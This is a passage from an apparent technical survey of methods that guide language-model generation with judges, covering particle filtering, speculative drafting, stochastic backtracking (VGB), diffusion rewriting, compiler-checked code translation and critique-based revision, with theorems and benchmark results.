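The particles can still become too alike. Each lottery deletes some prefixes and duplicates others, so after enough rounds all the remaining particles may share the same early steps. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) links this to overconfident judges and adds a stage that keeps the particles varied.

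### How many particles are enough

Golowich and colleagues proved a limit on how far the output of particle filtering can be from the tilted distribution. They measure the distance by total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of answers. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. The bound is

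error ≤ √( H² · C_act · (C_χ² + 1) / N )

- **H** is the number of steps and **N** the number of particles.
- **C_act** is action-level coverage, the largest factor by which one step can raise the true value of a prefix.
- **C_χ²** is the judge's error at its worst step. For prefixes of a given length, take the average ratio of the judge's value to the true value and the average ratio of the true value to the judge's, both over the tilted distribution. The error is the product of these two averages, minus 1.

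A perfect judge has an error of 0, and a judge that doubles every value does too, because particle filtering uses only relative weights. If a judge gives correct values for half the prefixes and values ten times too high for the other half, its average ratios are 5.5 and 0.55, which gives an error of about 2.

The bound is very loose. With ten steps, C_act = 2 and a perfect judge, it requires 20,000 particles to guarantee an error of 0.1, while stepwise rejection sampling would sample exactly with a single prefix.

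Some of this gap is real, though. With one particle, the lottery always picks that particle, so even a perfect judge has no effect. More generally, Golowich and colleagues proved that even with a perfect judge, ordinary particle filtering can need a number of particles proportional to √H, because each particle's chance of survival depends on which others are present.

Their remedy combines the two methods. The program picks a surviving prefix at random, the generator adds a step, and the program accepts it with probability V(new) / (η · V(old)), continuing until it has N accepted prefixes. The new bound is

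error ≤ (1/√N) × the sum over steps of √(judge's error at that step)

This is zero for a perfect judge, whatever N is. If the judge's error is 0.01 at each of ten steps, 100 particles guarantee a total error of 0.1, while the ordinary method needs about 20,200 when C_act = 2. With η = 2, each accepted step takes about two proposals.

No such method can do without extra particles entirely when the judge is imperfect. Golowich and colleagues call a method myopic if it chooses the survivors at each step without using scores from later steps. They constructed problems in which the judge is never wrong by more than a factor of about 20, but its scores reveal whether a choice was right only some steps afterwards. A myopic program must either commit all its particles to a guess or split them between the options, which leaves fewer for the next such choice. For long enough texts, any myopic method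 with at most

log H / (4 log log H)

particles will almost never produce some set of answers that should appear at least half the time. This limit grows extremely slowly, and for a million steps the formula gives only 1.3 particles. Its importance is theoretical, since it means that no fixed number of particles is enough for texts of every length. A method that looks ahead might avoid it.

Two sets of experiments tested the theory. In the first, a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote 64-token stories, and the researchers built 50 judges whose early scores favoured another style, such as a news article. The judge's error predicted how far the output strayed from its target, with a correlation of 0.81. (They used KL divergence for the judge's error, because the χ² version was too noisy to estimate.)

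The second set used mathematics problems, with a generator of about 1 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter judge. Golowich and colleagues ran particle filtering with 32 particles and best-of-32 on every MATH500 problem, 100 times each. Particle filtering was at least as accurate on the vast majority of problems. Results were similar on two years of the harder AIME competition. This problem-by-problem result is stronger evidence than a higher average, which could hide many problems where guidance lowers accuracy. But the comparison matches the number of answers but not the computation. Best-of-32 needs one judgement per answer, while particle filtering needs one per block, which can mean 32 or more judgements for each of the longest solutions.

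The judge's error did not predict accuracy on these problems. Sharpening the judge's scores often raised both its measured error and the share of correct answers. In the story experiments, the judge's errors were also far larger than the number of particles, so the bound gave no guarantee, but guidance still helped.

### Drafting with a smaller model

A small model can write most steps of a solution if a larger one writes the difficult ones. In ordinary speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. The acceptance rule preserves the large model's distribution exactly, so it rejects many good drafts just because the large model would have generated different wording.

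Liao and colleagues gave up that guarantee and let a process reward model decide:

1. The small model writes one step, ending at a blank line.
2. The judge scores it from 0 to 1.
3. If the score is at least 0.7, the program keeps the step.
4. Otherwise the large model writes the step, and the program keeps that version without another check.

With a 7-billion-parameter drafter, a 72-billion-parameter large model and a 7-billion-parameter judge, the method solved 88.0% of MATH500. The large model alone solved 85.6% and used more than four times as much computation. Best-of-64 with the drafter and the same judge reached 86.2%. Over six benchmarks, the method's lead over the large model was smaller, 72.7% to 71.8%. The method depends on a suitable judge. In a test on general instructions with an ordinary reward model as the judge, a 1-billion-parameter drafter and an 8-billion-parameter large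 model together won 19% of comparisons against a reference system, while the large model alone won 24%.

A method with a fixed threshold calls the large model whenever a draft step scores badly, even if the large model would do no better. *Arbitrage* (2025) therefore calls the large model only when that model is likely to write a higher-scoring step. *From Tokens to Steps* (2026) uses no trained judge and decides partly from the probabilities the model gives to the tokens in a step.

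Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, try to recover the large model's tilted distribution. The small model writes n versions of a step, and each gets the adjusted score

score + (1/w) · log( P_large / P_small )

where P_large and P_small are the probabilities that the two models give to that step, and w is the guidance strength. The program then draws one version with probability proportional to e^(w · adjusted score). Multiplying this by P_small, the probability that the small model wrote the step in the first place, cancels P_small and leaves P_large · e^(w · score), which is the tilted distribution of the large model. The large model has to read the drafts, but it can do so in one pass, much faster than writing them.

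If the adjusted score of the chosen step is below 0.5, the large model writes n versions of the step itself, and the program samples one of them using only the judge's score. With w = 20, a step loses about 0.35 points if it is a thousand times less likely under the large model than under the small one. This penalty can make the program reject a correct step with unusual wording, as in one example from Geuter and colleagues.

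They proved that, without this fallback, the method approaches the tilted distribution for each step as n grows. But the proof guarantees nothing at the settings they used. With w = 20 and scores up to 1, the required n contains a factor of e^40, so it exceeds 10^17 even if the two models are identical and the target accuracy is modest.

The experiments are more encouraging. With models of 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and n = 16, the program kept 91.5% of the drafted steps. It produced 51% more steps per second than choosing among 16 steps from the large model, and its accuracy was about 3% lower in relative terms. It also took slightly more steps per problem, so total time fell by about a quarter. In the same tests, the fixed threshold of 0.7 accepted 98% of the drafted steps, and accuracy stayed close to the small model's.

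### Dropping weak answers early

Speculative Rejection, which Sun, Haider and colleagues introduced in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (2024), starts from a practical fact about best-of-n. Each answer takes up more memory as it gets longer, so a processor that can hold only 120 finished replies can hold thousands of beginnings. The program uses that spare room:

1. The generator starts as many answers as the processor can hold, perhaps 5,000.
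2. It extends them all until memory is nearly full.
3. An ordinary reward model scores the unfinished answers.
4. The program deletes the lowest-scoring fraction, for example half, and the generator continues the rest.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 until the remaining answers are complete, then returns the highest-scoring one.

This works only if early scores predict final ones. For one prompt, Sun and colleagues generated 1,000 replies with an 8-billion-parameter model and scored them after 256 tokens and again at the end. Stopping every reply whose early score fell below a cutoff, set just under the early score of the reply that finished best, would have saved about 85% of the tokens. That cutoff is known only in hindsight, so the program deletes a fixed fraction of the replies instead.

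With an 8-billion-parameter generator, Speculative Rejection reached a reward on one processor that best-of-n needed 16 to 32 processors to match. Some of that difference may come from the software, since Sun and colleagues ran best-of-n on a standard library and their own method on a purpose-built system. In length-corrected comparisons judged by GPT-4-Turbo, Speculative Rejection beat best-of-120 70% of the time, while best-of-3,840 beat it 63% of the time, averaged over three generators of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The gain was smallest for a model already trained to follow instructions, partly because its replies were short, which left fewer chances to discard any.

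Speculative Rejection is an interactive method because the judge's scores on unfinished answers decide which ones continue. But the judge doesn't change the text of the answers that survive, so the program can't return anything better than best-of-n would have found by finishing the whole initial batch. If the program deletes nothing, the method is exactly best-of-n. Particle filtering differs from best-of-n because it replaces each deleted prefix with a copy of a more promising one, which the generator then continues in a new way.

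## Going back after a bad step

A particle filter can drop a bad prefix only while it still has a better one. Backtracking works with a single prefix, because the program deletes text it has already accepted and the generator continues from an earlier point. StepWiser's program also deletes text, but it decides whether to keep each chunk as soon as the chunk is finished and doesn't reconsider chunks it has accepted. Deleting accepted text is useful because many of a judge's errors are too small to catch at the step where they happen, or become apparent only later.

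### How small errors add up

In the a/b/c example, a good answer contains no c, and a perfect judge gives a and b the same value. Rohatgi and colleagues consider a judge with a slight bias. If it overvalues every prefix ending in a by 10%, the exact sampling rule picks a with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52.4%, instead of the correct 50%.

The surplus of a's grows in proportion to the length of the answer, while the random variation in their number grows only with the square root of the length. The last column gives the total variation distance from the tilted distribution.

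| Tokens | Correct average number of a's | Average with the biased judge | Surplus in standard deviations | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 52.4 | 0.5 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 524 | 1.5 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,238 | 4.8 | 0.98 |

At 10,000 tokens the output has almost nothing in common with the target, although no single score is off by more than 10%.

These answers still contain no c, so they only lose variety. In another example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the reward is lower too. The generator writes 0s and 1s at random, and each 1 multiplies the weight of the finished answer by e, so the tilted distribution has 1s in 73% of positions. The judge is one step late, giving each prefix the correct value for the prefix without its last token. Its scores are always within a factor of two of the correct values, but it gives a candidate 0 and a candidate 1 the same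 score. A method that only moves forward therefore gets no guidance and writes 1s half the time. A judge of mathematics might behave this way if it can't assess an equation until the generator has finished it.

Rohatgi and colleagues proved that errors don't compound when the judge's scores are the exact values for some other goal. This requires each prefix's score to equal the average score of its extensions. A judge built from the ratio of two language models' probabilities automatically meets this requirement, but a model trained to predict a number for each prefix usually doesn't.

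### VGB: add a token or delete one

Rohatgi and colleagues' remedy is VGB, short for value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking. It generalises a random walk that Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum published in 1989 for sampling the solutions of counting problems. Write V̂ for the judge's estimate of a value. From the current prefix p, the program chooses its next move as follows:

1. Adding token t gets the weight P(t | p) · V̂(p + t), as in the exact sampling rule.
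2. Deleting the last token of p gets the weight V̂(p).
3. The program rescales all these weights to sum to one and draws a move.

With the late judge, the program still can't tell a good token from a bad one when adding it. It can one token later, because the scores of the next candidates reflect the token already in place. It then deletes a 0 with probability 65% and a 1 with probability 41%. With the biased judge, the program adds too many a's, but it is also more likely to delete an a (51.2%) than a b (48.8%).

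These corrections cancel the judge's errors exactly in the long run. Consider the link between a prefix p and its extension p + t. If the program visits p in proportion to P(p) times the total weight of its moves, it crosses the link forwards at a rate proportional to

P(p) · P(t | p) · V̂(p + t) = P(p + t) · V̂(p + t)

The program moves back from p + t to p at the same rate as it moves forward from p to p + t, since deletion from p + t has weight V̂(p + t). This balance holds on every link, so these visiting rates stay constant. A complete answer has only one link, to the prefix one token shorter, so the program visits it in proportion to the answer's probability times its final score. If the final score is the true weight, this is the tilted distribution. Wrong scores for unfinished text change how long the program spends on unfinished text, but not the proportions of the complete answers.

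### The guarantee and its price

The main theorem makes two assumptions: the program has the exact reward for every complete answer, and the judge's score for every prefix is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value. For answers of H tokens, and ignoring smaller factors, it is then enough to make about

H² · (1 + ε)⁴ · log(1/δ)

moves. If the walk ends on a complete answer, that answer comes from a distribution within δ of the tilted one, in total variation. (In the version that Rohatgi and colleagues analyse, the program stays put half the time, so that the walk doesn't alternate between odd and even lengths.)

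The target accuracy δ can be as small as we like even if the judge stays inaccurate. A judge that is off by a factor of two makes the bound 16 times as large but doesn't bias the result. *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) extends VGB to generators of continuous data. In its controlled test, larger judge errors also slowed the sampler but left its accuracy about the same.

Even with a perfect judge, the walk takes H² moves on average to first reach length H, or 250,000 moves for 500 tokens. This is because the true value of a prefix is the average value of its extensions, so deletion has exactly as much weight as all additions combined, and the program goes back half the time. The theorem only guarantees that the walk ends on a complete answer with probability of about 1/H, so repeating the walk until it ends on one brings the total to H³ moves. Making the walk stay longer on complete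 answers brings the total back to H².

The amount of computation is more manageable if each move adds or deletes a whole step. A ten-step solution then needs about 100 moves, which is about the number of steps in ten complete solutions. But the program can't list every possible next step, so each move may take several proposals, in proportion to C_act.

Without the exact final reward, no method is guaranteed to reach the tilted distribution. Rohatgi and colleagues proved a weaker result for this case, and it requires the judge to be accurate only on average. The number of moves grows as H⁵, and most good answers keep at least a minimum share of their proper probability. For 20 tokens and a nearly perfect judge, the theorem guarantees that answers making up 90% of the tilted distribution each keep at least 1/9,600 of their proper probability.

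This result averages over text from the tilted distribution, but developers usually train a judge on text from the unguided generator. Rohatgi and colleagues constructed a case where a judge is extremely accurate on the generator's usual text but gives no information about an answer that should appear at least half the time.

### Matching brackets and writing test cases

Rohatgi and colleagues tested VGB on strings of round and square brackets, in which every bracket must close in the right order. They trained a transformer from scratch on strings of 32 mostly square brackets, then gave it an opening of 16 round brackets. The transformer completed this opening correctly 2.8% of the time. The judge was a small network with 64 hidden units at each position. Each method generated 3,000 completions without access to the true reward. The middle column counts moves for VGB and sampled tokens for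 best-of-8.

| Method | Correct | Average steps | Different correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 2.8% | 17 | 43 |
| Forward-only sampling | 58.0% | 17 | 132 |
| VGB | 93.2% | 393 | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 96.4% | 78 | 120 |
| Best of 8 candidates at every token | 97.5% | 136 | 18 |

VGB took 393 moves, compared with the 289 needed to write 17 tokens with a perfect judge. Adding momentum, which makes the walk tend to keep its direction, cut the number of moves by four fifths. Picking the best of eight tokens was more accurate than plain VGB and used less computation, but it wrote the same few answers over and over.

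In a follow-up with 12 openings and the true reward at the last position, the distribution of VGB's brackets was closer to the target than that of forward-only sampling for all 12 openings. VGB averaged about 416 steps. Drawing whole answers until one was correct took about 604 and gives the exact target distribution, so VGB saved less than a third of the steps. The momentum version was no closer to the target than forward-only sampling.

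The other main test used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model, to write Python test cases for a function that appends an item to a list. The aim was to match the distribution of valid test cases. VGB's error in the lengths of the lists was 69.8 (standard error 8.0), compared with 92.2 (standard error 6.6) for forward-only sampling, a gap of about two standard errors. The differences on the two other measures were within error. Forward-only sampling matched the types of items slightly better, and 37.4% of VGB's test cases were distinct, compared with 37.0% for forward-only sampling.

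VGB also produced valid test cases more often, but only when the judge's input averaged the generator's internal features over many tokens instead of using those of the latest token alone. Going back is of little use if the judge's input lacks information about the earlier text where the mistake is.

None of these tests involved mathematical reasoning, and most of the gains required more computation. The exception was an artificial task in which the judge learned to recognise some mistakes only one token late. On that task, VGB found correct answers faster than the forward-only method, and its advantage grew with length.

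### Caterpillar of Thoughts

VGB is designed to sample, but if one correct answer is enough, the program can go back more selectively. Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari (2026), in *Caterpillar of Thoughts*, study how a program that can resume from any partial solution it has reached can find a correct answer in the fewest steps on average. They assume the program is given the number of further steps the best strategy would need from each partial solution.

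The optimal strategy is to keep the partial solution with the fewest expected steps left and draw a continuation from it. If the continuation is better, it becomes the new starting point. Otherwise, the program discards it and draws again from the same solution. The program never needs to return to an older solution, because if that were the best plan after a disappointing draw, the older solution would already have been the best place to draw from. The solutions it explores therefore form a single path with discarded attempts branching off it.

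When each step succeeds half the time and failure is a dead end, completing 20 steps takes 40 draws on average if the model can go back, while only about one attempt in a million succeeds if it can't. Going back therefore reduces the number of draws as much as the judge did for the string of 20 zeros.

If the errors in the judge's estimates are random and the program can get fresh estimates, it can average them, and the search stays polynomial in the optimal number of steps. If an adversary chooses the errors, the search can become exponential even when the estimates are within a small percentage of the truth. This doesn't contradict the VGB theorem, which directly limits the factor by which the estimated chance of success can be wrong. Here the judge estimates distance, and a 10% error in a distance of 100 steps is ten steps, which can correspond to an enormous factor in the chance of success.

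The experiments used GPT-4 both to write the steps and to judge them. In the Game of 24, the player must combine four numbers to make 24. On 100 fairly hard games, the new method solved 81% with 15,300 tokens per game. Tree of Thoughts, an earlier method that explores level by level, solved 74% with 19,200. Chance could explain the seven-game gap. On 20 small crosswords, the new method completed three, and a shortened version of Tree of Thoughts completed one.

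The strategy in Azarmehr and colleagues' theorem returns only to the best solution so far. Because GPT-4's estimates are unreliable, their program instead chose its starting point at random among all earlier partial solutions, favouring those with better scores. The tests therefore support going back in general, but they don't show that returning only to the best solution is enough.

### Rewriting in diffusion language models

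VGB deletes from the end, so it must erase everything after an early mistake to fix that mistake. A masked diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over many passes, in any order, so a program can blank out a token anywhere without erasing what follows. In *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model*, Jeon, Vuong and Tao (2026) adapted the walk to such models and proved that the computation it needs still grows with the square of the length. They had to rebalance the moves, because a direct adaptation can take exponentially long.

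In a test on repairing faulty bracket strings with a generator of 12.9 million parameters, the new method fixed 99.4% with an average of 30 moves. The older method, which deletes only the last token, fixed 25.6% with an average of 128 moves, and adding momentum raised its success rate to 80.9%. The new method was less consistent when writing from scratch. It solved 92.0% of Sudoku puzzles without momentum and all of them with it, compared with 92.9% for the unguided model and 99.3% for best-of-16.

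Being able to replace any token doesn't guarantee that the replacement will be better. *Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model on small Sudoku puzzles. Blanking out only the incorrect cells in 77 failed solutions and letting the model fill them in again repaired just six. Blanking out some of the reasoning as well raised the number to 13. The surrounding text still supported the mistake, so the model usually made it again.

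DiVR rewrites whole blocks of 32 tokens. The judge shares the generator's weights, adds about 1% more parameters, and is trained on whether the generator's own answers turned out correct. After each block, it gives a score that predicts whether the answer will be right. If the score is below 0.5, the generator writes four alternatives, and the program keeps the original block unless one of them scores higher. The program does this at most three times per problem.

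On five mathematics and code benchmarks, DiVR raised the average accuracy of a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model from 35.3% to 43.4%, using 1.9 to 3.5 times as much computation as a single answer. Best-of-4 with the same judge was more accurate, at 44.9%, but DiVR used about 70% as much computation. The accuracy gap was wider for the instruction-tuned version of the model, where DiVR reached 44.8% and best-of-4 reached 49.8%.

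### When to return, how far and how often

VGB needs no threshold for going back, because the judge's scores set the probability of every deletion. Most practical systems use a threshold, but its value may matter less than the score it is applied to. On grade-school problems, DiVR's accuracy stayed between 77.5% and 79.2% with thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, while computation rose from 1.8 to 2.6 times that of a single answer. With the same rewriting procedure but different judges, accuracy was 78.8% with the trained judge, 72.2% with the generator's confidence in its own tokens, and 67.9% when the generator was asked whether its work was correct. Without any rewriting, accuracy was 68.7%.

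A drop in value after one step is hard to measure, which limits its use as a trigger for going back. *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (2026) estimated the chance of success before and after individual steps with 16 rollouts each, which was enough to establish a difference in only 2.3 to 24.0% of cases. A model with a small trained add-on for accepting or rejecting its own steps still gained 5.4 to 10.1 percentage points over writing one answer straight through, while using 21 to 40% more tokens. *LogicTrack* (2026), which checks reasoning with a logic solver, uses both the score of the new step and the running average over the verified steps. The average can reveal a run of mediocre steps even if none of them is bad enough to reject alone.

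How far to go back depends on where the mistake began, which is often early. Of the 154 grade-school problems that DiVR repaired, 114 had their first change in the opening block, where the generator decides how to interpret the question. Rewriting only a later block would have kept the wrong interpretation. In the bracket experiments, the judge's average score fell soon after the first error, so a program can use the start of that drop to estimate where the mistake began.

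Returning to the same prefix also restores the same probabilities. If the generator writes a particular wrong line 95% of the time, there is a 77% chance that five more attempts will all repeat it. In Oh and colleagues' Sudoku tests, a wrong digit had an average probability of 87% when the model filled its cell again, and 96% after 16 more passes. The program can raise the temperature, go back further or give the generator new information. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) does the last of these with AI agents. An agent can ask to return to an earlier state when its actions repeat without progress or rest on a wrong assumption, and it brings back a note about what went wrong. The note changes the generator's probabilities, so VGB's guarantee no longer applies. Forbidding repeats would also break the guarantee, because the balance between adding and deleting requires that the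 program can make the same move again.

The theorem also requires the walk to continue after it first reaches a complete answer. In their experiments, Rohatgi and colleagues stopped there to save time, which they acknowledge can bias the output. In a two-token version of the a/b/c example, with the biased judge and exact final rewards, forward-only sampling starts the answer with "a" 52.4% of the time. With VGB, the figure is 51.2% if the walk stops at the first complete answer, and it approaches 50% if the walk continues.

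A program also needs a limit on its attempts. In the test of stories without the letter e, a forward-only method redrew tokens whenever all its candidates contained an e. It took 148,251 steps to write one 16-token sentence, probably because the earlier words left almost no continuation without an e. Deleting some of those words after a few dozen failures would have taken less computation.

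## Compilers, written criticism and safety filters as judges

Most of the judges described so far return a number, but a compiler returns an error message and a line number, a critic returns a written comment, and a safety filter can return a stop signal. The error message or comment can also go into the prompt for the next attempt, where it changes what the generator is likely to write.

### Checking code before it is finished

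A compiler turns source code into a program that a computer can run, and it rejects code that breaks the rules of the language. Zhou, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiers in the Loop*, ran compilers on code that a language model was still writing. Their method, Decoding Time Verification (DTV), translates programs from C to Rust and from JavaScript to TypeScript. In both cases the new language has stricter rules than the old one. A controller chooses among six actions:

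1. Generate: the generator writes to the end of the next statement, block or function.
2. Verify: the controller runs the compiler on the code so far.
3. Commit: if every check passes, the controller saves the code as a point to return to.
4. Roll back: if a check fails, it deletes the code back to an earlier point.
5. Feedback: it adds the error message to the prompt.
6. Terminate: it stops when the program is complete, or abandons the attempt when the same error keeps returning.

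Unfinished code almost never compiles, partly because its last brackets are still open, so DTV closes them in a temporary copy before each check. It also ignores errors that later code may resolve, such as a call to a function that the generator hasn't written yet.

| When | What the check covers | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| After a statement, block or function in Rust | Types, and the rules on which code may use or change a value | Names, types and modules with no definition yet |
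| After a statement, block or function in TypeScript | Missing type annotations and most other compiler errors | Undefined names and modules, mismatched types, missing properties |
| At the end of the program | All errors from the same tools | TypeScript's optional strict rules |

Some mistakes cause a compile error only several lines later. In Rust, passing a value to a function can transfer ownership of it, so a later line that prints the value won't compile. The fix is to pass a copy in the earlier line, which the compiler had already accepted. DTV first deletes only the latest statement. If the same error returns several times, it deletes the enclosing block, or the whole function if no block is open.

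In one translation, the compiler reported that a variable called "sold" could not change. Three rewrites of the offending line failed. The controller then deleted the block containing the variable's declaration, and the generator finished the program in 652 tokens. A version of DTV that could delete only single statements used up its limit of 3,600 tokens on the same program. But deleting more can also make things worse. In another case, the controller erased everything written so far, and the generator never reached a working translation.

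### Results against checking finished programs

Zhou and colleagues gave each translation a budget of 16 tokens for every token in the original program, including deleted text. The main baseline writes a complete program, compiles it and rewrites it using the errors, until the program passes or the budget runs out. DTV can also start again this way when an attempt fails. The generator is Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters. The tests used 300 C programs and 150 JavaScript packages. The token columns give the average number of tokens written per token of the original.

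| Method | C to Rust, passed | Tokens | JavaScript to TypeScript, passed | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, checked at the end | 16.3% | 1.55 | 4.7% | 1.10 |
| One attempt with DTV | 47.0% | 2.00 | 21.3% | 2.77 |
| Repeated attempts, checked at the end | 72.3% | 7.18 | 33.3% | 11.48 |
| Repeated attempts with DTV | 82.0% | 5.28 | 46.0% | 10.11 |

On 200 of the C programs, DTV passed 84.5% and best-of-32 passed 44.5%, even though best-of-32 wrote five times as many tokens. On JavaScript, best-of-n passed 7% whether n was 1 or 32, probably because every sample left out the same type annotations. The baseline that rewrites is the fairer comparison because it also receives the error messages, and DTV beats it by 10 to 13 points.

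That lead depends on the generator. With a 30-billion-parameter model, DTV raised the pass rate from 92% to 97% on Rust and from 57% to 66% on TypeScript. With Gemma-4-E4B, a small Google model, DTV lowered the rate on Rust from 93.5% to 86.0%, although it was ahead at less than half that budget. Gemma's remaining failures seem to be cases where starting over helps more than a local repair.

Generating fewer tokens doesn't always save time. With Qwen3-4B, DTV took 193 seconds per C program compared with 245 for its rival, but 1,091 seconds per JavaScript package compared with 589. One check takes about 0.05 seconds in Rust and 1.8 seconds in TypeScript. At about 260 checks per package, the TypeScript checks take nearly eight minutes, which accounts for almost all of the extra time.

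Zhou and colleagues describe other systems that check unfinished code. EG-CFG runs Python line by line and uses the results to guide the generator. VerMCTS searches over partial programs using a proof checker, and Hydra uses a modified C/C++ compiler that reads the code as it arrives. DTV works with unmodified compilers, but every new language needs its own rules for completing fragments and for deciding which errors to ignore.

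### What a passed check leaves open

A program can compile and still do the wrong thing. Zhou and colleagues ran the C programs and their Rust translations on the same inputs and compared the outputs. Only 8.3% of DTV's translations compiled and matched the original on every input, compared with 9.3% for the rival, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About nine in ten of the DTV translations that compiled failed to match the original on at least one input.

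DTV improved what the compiler measures but had little effect on the translations' behaviour. This isn't surprising, because the compiler had no access to the C program and so had no information about what the translation should do. The pass rates also depend on the compiler settings. With TypeScript's strict rules turned on, DTV's pass rate fell from 46.0% to 26.7% and the rival's from 33.3% to 20.7%.

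Passing every test would not prove that the two programs agree on other inputs, or that the translation is safe to use where security matters. Passing a check on unfinished code proves even less. The controller is supposed to save only code that can still become a passing program, but the compiler can't guarantee this, as happened with the variable that could not change. The compiler is a weaker judge than the idealised yes-or-no check of Botta and colleagues, which accepts a prefix only if some valid ending exists.

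### How a comment reaches the next attempt

DTV delivers an error message in one of two ways. It can insert the message into the code as a comment, so that the generator continues directly below it. If that fails, it sends a new request that quotes the faulty code and the error and asks for a minimal correction. In both cases the message becomes part of the text that the generator reads, so the probability of the next token changes from

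P(token | original program, code so far)

to

P(token | original program, error message, code so far)

Without the message, deleting the code would only restore the old probabilities. Zhou and colleagues measured the messages' effect on 100 C programs by keeping the checks and deletions but withholding the messages during each attempt. The final pass rate fell from 85% to 74%, and the share that passed on the first attempt fell from 44% to 21%. Ending the attempt at the first error gave a final pass rate of 70%. Deleting only single statements gave 79%, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

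*Critique-GRPO* (2025), a training method that uses written critiques, gives a mathematical reason to expect such gains. If each critique identifies the first wrong step, a search can settle one step at a time, so the number of attempts grows linearly with the length of the solution instead of exponentially. A judge of prefixes reduced the number of attempts in the same way for the string of 20 zeros. The benefit therefore comes from locating the error, and an accurate score for each step would locate it equally well. The argument also assumes that the critic is always right.

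Establishing what written comments add to a score is harder. *Dancing with Critiques* (2025) uses a model's written comments on its own steps to guide a search, and acknowledges that it is difficult to directly compare the information in comments and scores. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) trains a single model to write a step, then a comment and a score for that step, then the next step. Training starts with worked examples and continues with rewards for sound reasoning, consistent critiques and the right format. This design needs no second model, and each comment is already in the context when the next step begins. However, a model that has misread the problem may misjudge its own step for the same reason.

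### Correcting agents during and after a task

A software agent reads files, edits code and runs commands, and one task can take hundreds of actions. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) points out that testing the final code gives little information about which actions mattered. Its judge scores the intermediate steps against a written rubric, which gives the agent more frequent feedback during training. The judge can also compare candidate actions while the agent works and discard the weaker ones.

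In Reinforced Agent, which Zhou and colleagues discuss as related work, a reviewer model reads each tool call, such as a command or a database query, before the system runs it. Checking first matters more for agents than for text, because deleting tokens doesn't restore a deleted file or unsend an email.

Interaction-as-a-Judge instead waits until there is a complete application to operate. Chi and colleagues started with games that violated a known requirement, such as the player being able to stand on platforms. An agent based on GPT 5.6 Luna changed the code, played the game, and used what it observed to make the next repair. Within five attempts it repaired 75.5% of the broken requirements, compared with 55.4% for the same model when it could only read the code. The agent that played the games was already ahead after the first attempt.

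A stronger model, GPT 5.6 Sol, decided whether the repairs had worked. In a separate test against human-verified labels, Sol recognised 92.1% of working requirements but only 71.1% of broken ones, so both repair rates are probably too high. The gap between them is more reliable, because it persisted when Sol judged the repairs from the code alone. The main drawback is the price, because an agent that plays step by step calls a model before every action, and Chi and colleagues mostly had to use the cheaper Luna.

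Playing the game reveals an early mistake too late to stop it from spreading. A compiler can catch a mistake in time, but a game in which the player falls through the floor can still compile.

### Advice from a judge that lacks the requirements

Written advice can also make an answer worse. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) begins with a question about the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. A system retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't contain enough information. A judge that saw only this careful reply found no fault with it in three runs. When the judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

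In the main experiment, a model revised 1,080 responses to IFEval, a test whose instructions include requirements that a program can check, such as a maximum length or a required keyword. The original responses met 84% of the 1,664 requirements. The judge saw each response but not the instruction. After one revision based on the judge's advice, the responses met only 70%. The revisions met 90 requirements that the originals had missed but failed 331 that the originals had met.

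When the model was told to revise without advice, it fixed 98 and broke 56. The advice therefore didn't help it fix more, but led it to break about six times as many. In 185 of the 331 cases where it broke something after advice, the judge had complained about a requirement that the response already met. The other 146 were side effects of edits to something else.

On a subset of 300 responses, the pass rate fell with each of three rounds, from 85.1% to 73.1%, 70.6% and then 68.3%. Acting only on the judge's most serious criticism reduced the harm by about 60%. A more realistic judge, which was given the user's request but none of the requirements on length, format or keywords, still lowered the pass rate by 8 points.

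Kumar and colleagues repeated the one-round test with a second judge and on two other tasks, answering questions about a supplied text (HaluEval) and doing grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K). The table gives the change in percentage points. Its IFEval figures come from a smaller sample than the main experiment used.

| Advice | IFEval | HaluEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only told to revise | +5.9 | −3.0 | −19.3 |
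| Gemini judge without the material | −12.0 | −3.7 | −3.7 |
| Gemini judge with the material | +4.8 | +1.3 | −2.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 without the material | −9.2 | −7.3 | −3.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 with the material | +7.1 | +15.7 | +5.7 |

Advice from a judge without access to the material lowered the score every time, although on arithmetic the loss was within the margin of error. With access to the material, one judge gave useful advice, but the other did not do so reliably. Revision is also risky without advice. On arithmetic, simply telling the model to revise turned 69 of 265 correct solutions into incorrect ones, perhaps because the request implied that something was wrong.

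The same study compared forms of advice on IFEval. A score from 1 to 5 raised the pass rate by 3.6 points, free text by 5.9, and an exact list of the failed requirements by 7.4. An instruction to revise with no advice also raised it by 5.9 points. The free text wrongly criticised 52% of the requirements that responses already met. Compiler messages probably helped so much in DTV because a compiler is rarely wrong about which rule the code breaks.

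These experiments revised complete answers. A critic that comments on every step gives advice many more times per answer, so frequent false complaints could do more damage. The critic needs the question, the sources and any separate instructions, but it may not need all of them in full. In another experiment, a judge given only the source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, found nearly as many errors as one given everything (90.8% against 92.7%), but raised about a tenth more false alarms.

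### Removing objects that aren't in the picture

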